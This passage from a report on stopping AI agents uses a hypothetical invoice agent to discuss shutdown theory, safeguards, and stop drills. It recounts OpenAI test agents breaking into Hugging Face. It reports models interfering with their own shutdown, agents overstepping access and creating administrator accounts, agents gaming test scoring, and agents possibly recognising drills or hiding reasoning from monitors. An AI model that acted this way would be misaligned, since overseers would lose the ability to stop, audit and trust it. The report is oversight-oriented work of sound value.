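Absolute priority has its own drawback when the agent is uncertain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which develops such rankings for agents that plan over many steps, explains that the smallest improvement in the first priority outweighs any improvement in the second. If the invoice agent followed such a ranking literally, it would spend all day checking that stop commands could reach it, even if this lowered the chance of missing one by only a billionth, and the suppliers would go unpaid. The company could tell it to ignore chances below some threshold,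 but that would allow the kind of trade-offs the ranking was meant to exclude.

The rule also has to cover the time before the command. If the first priority is only to obey a stop command once it is given, an option in which nobody ever gives one counts as fully obedient. The two options then tie, so the agent chooses between them based on the unpaid invoices and again has a reason to discourage people from pressing the button. The first priority would also have to rule out influencing people's decision, which is harder to define. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that even the basic rule is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. Perez adds that their solution depends on surroundings that can bring the system to a safe state, which the agent's ranking can't provide.

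A few writers propose giving the agent shutdown as its goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that such an agent would act as a tripwire, because if it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of causing harm. Vincent Conitzer's version, which Perez describes, adds a second goal of useful work, which the agent pursues while it is too weak to shut itself down. Soares and colleagues' worry about rewards that are too high applies here, since the agent might do harm to make people stop it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this worry is less serious than it seems. Conitzer's version also relies on developers to stop building stronger systems once one has shut itself down, and no design can guarantee that they will.

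### Do the results apply to today's language models?

These results all describe agents that consistently maximise something, but the models inside today's AI agents weren't built to do that. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to produce answers that people or automated tests rate highly. It has no explicit score to maximise when it processes the day's invoices. Its choices can change with the wording of a request, so it lacks the consistency that Thornley's theorems require. An invoice agent that reads "stop" in its instructions will usually stop, because that is how most text and most training examples continue. On this view, the theorems don't describe any machine built so far.

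The theorems don't predict what a particular language model will do, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean the model is safe to stop. A model with inconsistent preferences might obey a command and then ignore the same command when it is worded differently. Developers also increasingly train models to finish long tasks, and rewarding completion pushes the models towards the kind of agent the theorems describe. In controlled tests, some models have already interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task.

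Perez cautions that such tests use artificial dilemmas, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. So the experiments show that a language model can resist being stopped, and the theorems give a reason why greater usefulness might make this more likely. A company that buys an agent can't tell by inspecting it whether it will resist, and can't check which scores the developer used in training, so it is safer to assume that the agent may not cooperate.

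### Safeguards that don't need the agent's cooperation

The practical test for each safeguard is whether it would still work if the agent did whatever best served its task. The table applies this test to the invoice company.

| Safeguard | What it needs from the agent |
|---|---|
| An instruction to stop when told | Obedience |
| Ten seconds to record its latest payment before a shutdown | An accurate record |
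| Approval based on the agent's own description of a payment | An accurate description |
| Approval based on the payment order held at the gateway | Nothing, if the agent has no other way to pay |
| The gateway's caps and payment block | Nothing, if the agent can't change the gateway's settings |
| Revoking the agent's credentials | Nothing, if it can't issue new ones or use someone else's |
| The bank's daily limit on the account | Nothing, if the agent can't ask the bank to raise it |

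The first three are still worth having, since a stop is quicker and tidier when the agent cooperates. But the company shouldn't count on them when it calculates the most it could lose. Off-switches built into chips would belong with the others, since they work without the agent's cooperation.

Each "nothing" depends on a condition that the company can check against its action inventory. For every permission, someone should ask whether it gives the agent access to the gateway, the logs, the account that issues credentials or the schedule that restarts programs. A permission to "update system settings" could let the agent raise its own cap, though it may look harmless next to a permission to pay suppliers. The company should remove such permissions even if the agent has never used them.

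The company can also reduce what the agent loses by stopping. It can assign tasks that end each day instead of an open-ended goal to clear all invoices, and exclude stops from any measure it uses to compare or retrain agents. If the agent's monthly rating falls whenever a clerk blocks payments, the rating rewards anything that makes clerks less likely to block them.

Soares and colleagues would object to relying on outside controls alone. They think it unwise to build a system that has a reason to resist and merely lacks the means, because a system more capable than its designers might find a way they overlooked. Perez draws the opposite lesson from the same research. He argues that because nobody can yet build an agent that is guaranteed to stop when told, stopping it has to depend on controls it can't alter. The two positions conflict less for an invoice agent than for a much more capable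 system. The invoice agent can move money only through a gateway and a bank that other people run, so the company can check those two controls without knowing what the agent prefers. A system that writes and runs its own code across many companies' servers has far more routes to the outside world, and its owner may be unable to list them all. Before giving an agent that much access, the owner would need evidence about its incentives as well as its permissions.

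## Test the stop and learn from incidents

The invoice company can check on paper that its agent has no access to the gateway's settings, but it has to test the stop to know whether it works. A stop that nobody has used can fail, for example, because the gateway password has expired, the bank's telephone number is out of date, or nobody added a new sub-agent's credential to the list.

### A drill for the invoice agent

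A drill should test people as well as software, so it begins with the kind of signal that a real fault would produce. The company picks a day with few urgent invoices and has two clerks ready to pay those by hand. Someone outside the accounts office, such as an internal auditor, then runs the drill:

1. **Set the pass mark beforehand.** For example, Joan Peters, the payments manager, must block payments within 15 minutes of the third complaint, and nothing belonging to the agent may still be running 40 minutes after the order to shut it down.
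2. **Trigger the stop without warning.** Three suppliers that have received their money agree to report it missing on the same morning. Peters and the IT staff don't know the date.
3. **Time each stage.** The auditor takes the times from telephone records and logs, because people's memories of an emergency are unreliable.
4. **Check the halt from outside the agent.** The auditor asks the bank whether any order arrived after the block, tries to log in with every revoked credential, looks for accounts that are missing from the inventory, and confirms that both sub-agents have ended. The retry job runs only every half hour, so a check after ten minutes could miss it.
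5. **Restore service.** Peters and Anita Shah, the head of IT, account for every invoice before the agent restarts.
6. **Record the failures.** These include near misses, such as a stop that worked only because the deputy came in on his day off.

The auditor also needs a code word that ends the drill, in case a real fault begins in the middle of it.

Here is an invented result. The last column shows how much money a corrupted list of bank accounts would have misdirected during each stage, at about $4,200 a minute.

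| Stage | Time | Cost in a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| The third complaint reaches Peters | 19 minutes | $79,000 |
| Peters decides to block payments | 4 minutes | $17,000 |
| She logs in to the gateway and blocks them | 1 minute | $4,000 |
| Shah verifies the request and orders the full shutdown | 17 minutes | Nothing more, since payments have stopped |
| The last process ends | 11 minutes | Nothing more |

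The company failed its own test because the block took 24 minutes instead of 15. A faster gateway would save at most $4,000. For most of the 24 minutes, a complaint sat in a shared mailbox, so the cheapest improvement is to send such complaints straight to Peters's phone.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a stop fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* independent drills without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. This limit is about 5% after 60 drills and 1% after 300.

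One failure in 60 drills raises the upper limit from 5% to nearly 8%. The company would then need 93 drills in total, with no further failures, to bring the limit back below 5%.

Industrial engineers can judge such numbers against IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems that sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that a plant needs no more than once a year, the level depends on the average chance that it fails when needed. The table shows how many clean drills it would take to demonstrate the minimum for each level.

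| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean drills required | Time at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 | 7 months |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 years |
| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 58 years |
| 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 580 years |

Sixty clean drills would thus put the invoice agent's stop in the range of level 1, the lowest. Engineers establish level 3 by calculating from the known failure rates of parts such as sensors and valves, not by running drills, and the standard also sets requirements for how they design the system and write its software. There is no comparable failure data for the model, the most unpredictable part of an AI agent, so a company shouldn't claim one of these levels based on drills alone.

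The engineers' calculation gives a second reason to hold drills. If a stop breaks unnoticed λ times a year on average, and someone tests and repairs it every *T* years, it is out of order about λ*T* ÷ 2 of the time. A stop that breaks once every ten years and is tested once a year will be broken about 5% of the time. With weekly tests, that falls to 0.1%. A drill can also find a specific fault, such as an expired password, even if it adds little to the statistics.

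Expense and disruption limit how much evidence the company can collect from tests. Blocking payments for an hour costs about $200, so 300 tests would cost $60,000 and take about 14 months at one per working day. A full shutdown can take days to reverse, and if the company can tolerate only four a year, 60 tests will take 15 years. The company can therefore learn a good deal about its payment block but very little about its full shutdown, which is a reason to rely on the block in an emergency.

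### When the arithmetic stops working

The rule assumes that every drill tests the same system. If the company replaces the model inside its agent after the 50th of 60 clean drills, only the last ten tested the current agent, and ten clean drills give an upper limit of about 26%. The earlier 50 still count for the parts that stayed the same, such as the gateway. The company should keep separate counts for the gateway, the credentials, the staff and the agent's own response, and restart only the counts that a change affects.

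The drills must also resemble real emergencies. Sixty test stops, all run at ten on Tuesday mornings, provide little evidence about whether the stop will work on a Saturday night, when one person is on call, or on the last day of the month.

A harder problem arises if the agent can recognise a drill. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. A language model can respond to signs of a test, such as made-up names or a suspiciously neat dilemma, without being programmed to do so. Suppose the agent recognises nine drills in ten and always stops in those. Only about six of 60 clean drills would then be informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 39% instead of 5%. If it recognises every drill, the results set no upper limit on how often it would fail to stop in a real case. The company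 can't correct for this, because it doesn't know which drills the agent recognised.

It can make the problem smaller by using real stops as evidence. Each time a clerk blocks payments on a false alarm, or the IT staff halt the agent for maintenance, the company can record what happened exactly as it would in a drill. Recognising a drill also makes no difference to controls that work without the agent's cooperation, such as revoking its credentials. (Staff can recognise drills too, particularly if the auditor always holds them in the first week of the quarter.)

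### What tests of current models support

In controlled experiments, some current AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. These experiments can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers choose circumstances that might provoke it. They make it obvious that a shutdown will keep the model from finishing its task, and they give the model a way to block the shutdown.

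The alternative is to interrupt an agent during ordinary work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) adds shutdown requests to existing agent tasks, in six interruption scenarios. This is closer to what the invoice company would do to its own agent, but it tests only whether an agent complies with a request, not whether it would try to prevent anyone from making one. It also covers only goals given in the task. An agent that had acquired an unwanted goal in training might resist more strongly.

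Both gaps are difficult to close without making the test artificial again. To measure prevention, *ShutdownMod* suggests putting the shutdown mechanism inside the agent's working environment, where the agent could tamper with it. A well-run company would keep the mechanism out of reach, so the result would apply to an agent with permissions it shouldn't have. The result would still be useful because companies do make mistakes with permissions.

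The instructions and software around a model can greatly change its behaviour. OpenAI measured this for a related problem, agents that attack computer systems outside their assigned task. It ran the same kind of hacking test twice, once with the brief, general instructions it uses to evaluate research models and once with the instructions and software that surround its models in commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the commercial setup reduced the tendency to attack other systems by a factor of more than 100.

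The lower rate applies to a model with particular instructions and software, so it should not be taken as the true rate. A company that removes these, as OpenAI had for its own evaluations, will see the higher rate again. The company also measured its own products, and it measured attacks rather than shutdowns. But the difference is large enough to show that nobody should quote a rate from a contrived test as the rate for ordinary use, or the reverse.

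A low failure rate also matters more to organisations that stop more agents. If a model ignores one stop command in 1,000, a company that stops one agent a week can expect this about once every 19 years, while a provider that stops 10,000 agents a day can expect it ten times a day.

An agent can also fail by obeying a stop command from someone with no authority to give it. *ShutdownMod* proposes an automated search for forged requests that agents accept. The company should count these failures separately from failures to stop, since an agent that obeys everyone would get a perfect score for compliance.

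### How people stopped the Hugging Face intrusion

Real incidents test parts of the stop procedure that drills leave out, above all whether anyone knows which system to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The table covers only the attempts to notice and stop the agents, and relies mostly on OpenAI's account.

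| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff on call trace it to one of the tests and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal service. It takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detects the intrusion and ends it. |
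| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19–20 July | New alerts lead OpenAI to its own agents. It stops the tests and tells Hugging Face. |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work involving that family of research models. |
| 29 July | They find one more version of the model still in use and shut it down. |

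Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that software using language models to sort security alerts had linked several signals and flagged the intrusion. The company's staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

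Hugging Face could do all this without knowing whose agents they were, but it could protect only its own systems. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, agents in OpenAI's tests were still running and gained access to some of OpenAI's internal systems. Only OpenAI could halt them, but it didn't yet know it needed to.

Perez counts four days from Hugging Face's announcement to the identification of the source on 20 July. Identification took nine days from the start of the intrusion, and OpenAI publicly confirmed its role on the tenth day.

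The earliest chance to stop was the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another internal team had seen similar behaviour a month before that alert. The people in charge of incident response didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The responders' decision is easier to understand because the test asked agents to hack, which makes suspicious activity hard to tell from assigned work.

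Stopping that day might only have delayed the intrusion. OpenAI interrupted the tests in early July, made repairs and resumed them within two days. It dates the first events of the breach to the next day. The restart therefore deserves as much attention as the failure to stop earlier. OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew about, as Knight Capital had after its earlier trading loss, but the agents found another fault.

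The shutdown was slow to complete. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, none of which could have been on a list made beforehand. The last version of the model turned up six days after staff had reported everything shut down. Step 4 of the invoice company's drill tests for this fault.

### What the companies and reviewers recommended

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, at any hour for the most severe alerts. Its most important change is that staff should pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, a run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools that halt every test of a given kind at once, and others that end a test if nobody answers the alert.

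Thirty minutes suits a research test better than a payment system. The invoice agent could misdirect $125,000 in that time, so its clerks should keep blocking payments before they investigate.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is weak evidence that it would catch the next one, because the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident. Staff also received an alert on 27 June, but it didn't lead to a stop. The new rule on pausing addresses that failure directly if people follow it even at night during an expensive experiment, which unannounced drills could test.

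After the agents moved through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. It also recommends preparing investigation tools before an incident. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. A company that depends on an AI model to read its logs should test it on realistic logs during a drill.

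METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates how much AI systems can do on their own, wants AI companies to record all such incidents and investigate the worst ones thoroughly. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it proposes that independent researchers lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data. METR would also ask whether the planned fixes address the cause, which matters here because OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by forbidden means.

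OpenAI commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the decision of 27 June or the shutdown from 19 to 29 July. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but has to rely on OpenAI's account of the two episodes that matter most for stopping them.

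### What longer runs and more agents change

The longer a system runs between checks, the more harm a fault can do. If a fault starts at a random moment and continues until the next check, it lasts on average half the interval between checks. For a corrupted list of bank accounts, the average loss would be $125,000 with hourly checks and $1 million with one check per eight-hour day.

A more capable agent cannot necessarily go longer between checks. Researchers often measure capability by a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Zhu and Cai warn against reading this as the time an agent can safely run unattended. Most uses require a success rate far above 50%, and the test tasks are cleaner than real work. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may still need a check every ten minutes if it can spend money.

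Long runs also make each stop more disruptive, because more unfinished work depends on the agent. This tempts people to postpone the stop, and the formal results on shutdown suggest that a sufficiently goal-directed agent would have more reason to avoid being stopped.

The number of agents matters because a stop has to reach all of them. About 1,200 agents took part in the OpenAI tests that the outside reviewers examined, and some 700 joined the attack. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 99.9% chance of halting, the chance that all of them halted would be 0.999^1,200, or about 30%. For a 95% chance of halting them all, each could fail only about once in 23,000 stops, and demonstrating that would take around 70,000 tests without a failure.

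Agents aren't independent of one another. A single control that they all depend on, such as a gateway or a shared network connection, can halt 1,200 agents as easily as one, but if it fails, they all keep running. The owner therefore needs at least two such controls that don't share a weakness. Agents can also leave things behind for others. In OpenAI's tests, a different model picked up access that earlier agents had left in the system, so stopping the earlier agents wouldn't have been enough without a clean-up.

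The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, too many for people to follow. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 73 working days to read them. Developers therefore use AI models to monitor the reasoning that many agents write out as they work. OpenAI found that its agents were very explicit in this text about their attempts to deceive the test's scoring system, so monitoring it can provide an early warning. If later models wrote their reasoning in a form that people and monitors couldn't interpret, or left out the important parts, only their actions would be visible, and both the alert and the stop would come later.

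In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR expected that unauthorised deployments of AI agents that could withstand a company's efforts to shut them down would become substantially more plausible within months. The July incident was less severe than this, because OpenAI could end the tests once it had traced the attack to them. METR's prediction is a judgement about a trend, which a company can also look for in its own records.

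### Signs that a stop is becoming less reliable

A pass or fail result gives little information. If the failure rate of the invoice agent's stop rose from 1% to 5%, the company would typically see three failures in its next 60 weekly drills instead of none or one, and those drills would take more than a year. Measurements that produce a number every time can reveal a decline much sooner.

| Measurement | Warning sign |
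|---|---|
| Time from the first signal to the block, and from the shutdown order to the last process ending | The slowest cases get slower, even if the average doesn't |
| Actions the agent takes after a stop command | Any increase, including harmless actions |
| Stops in which the agent ignored the command and an outside control had to halt it | More of them after a change of model |
| Processes, copies or credentials that staff find after declaring the stop complete | Any at all, and longer delays in finding them |
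| Compliance in announced tests compared with ordinary maintenance stops | A widening gap, which suggests that the agent recognises tests |
| Alerts that staff closed without a stop and that later proved real | More of them, or longer delays before the truth emerges |
| Planted violations that the monitor of the agent's reasoning detects | A falling share |

The stops in the third row may give the earliest warning. They show that the agent's cooperation is failing while the outside controls still hold, which leaves time to replace the model or reduce its permissions. A company that records only the outcome will miss this warning and count each stop as a success, because the payments ceased and nobody lost money.

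The last row applies the planted-error test for human reviewers to the monitoring software. The company needs this test because a lack of alerts could mean that the agent is behaving well or that the monitor can no longer interpret its input.

Developers could publish the same measurements for each new model, with the number of stops as well as the number of failures. The Decoder reports that METR counted 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The count shows that this has happened at several companies, but not whether the problem is growing, because it also depends on how many tasks the agents performed and how carefully the companies looked.
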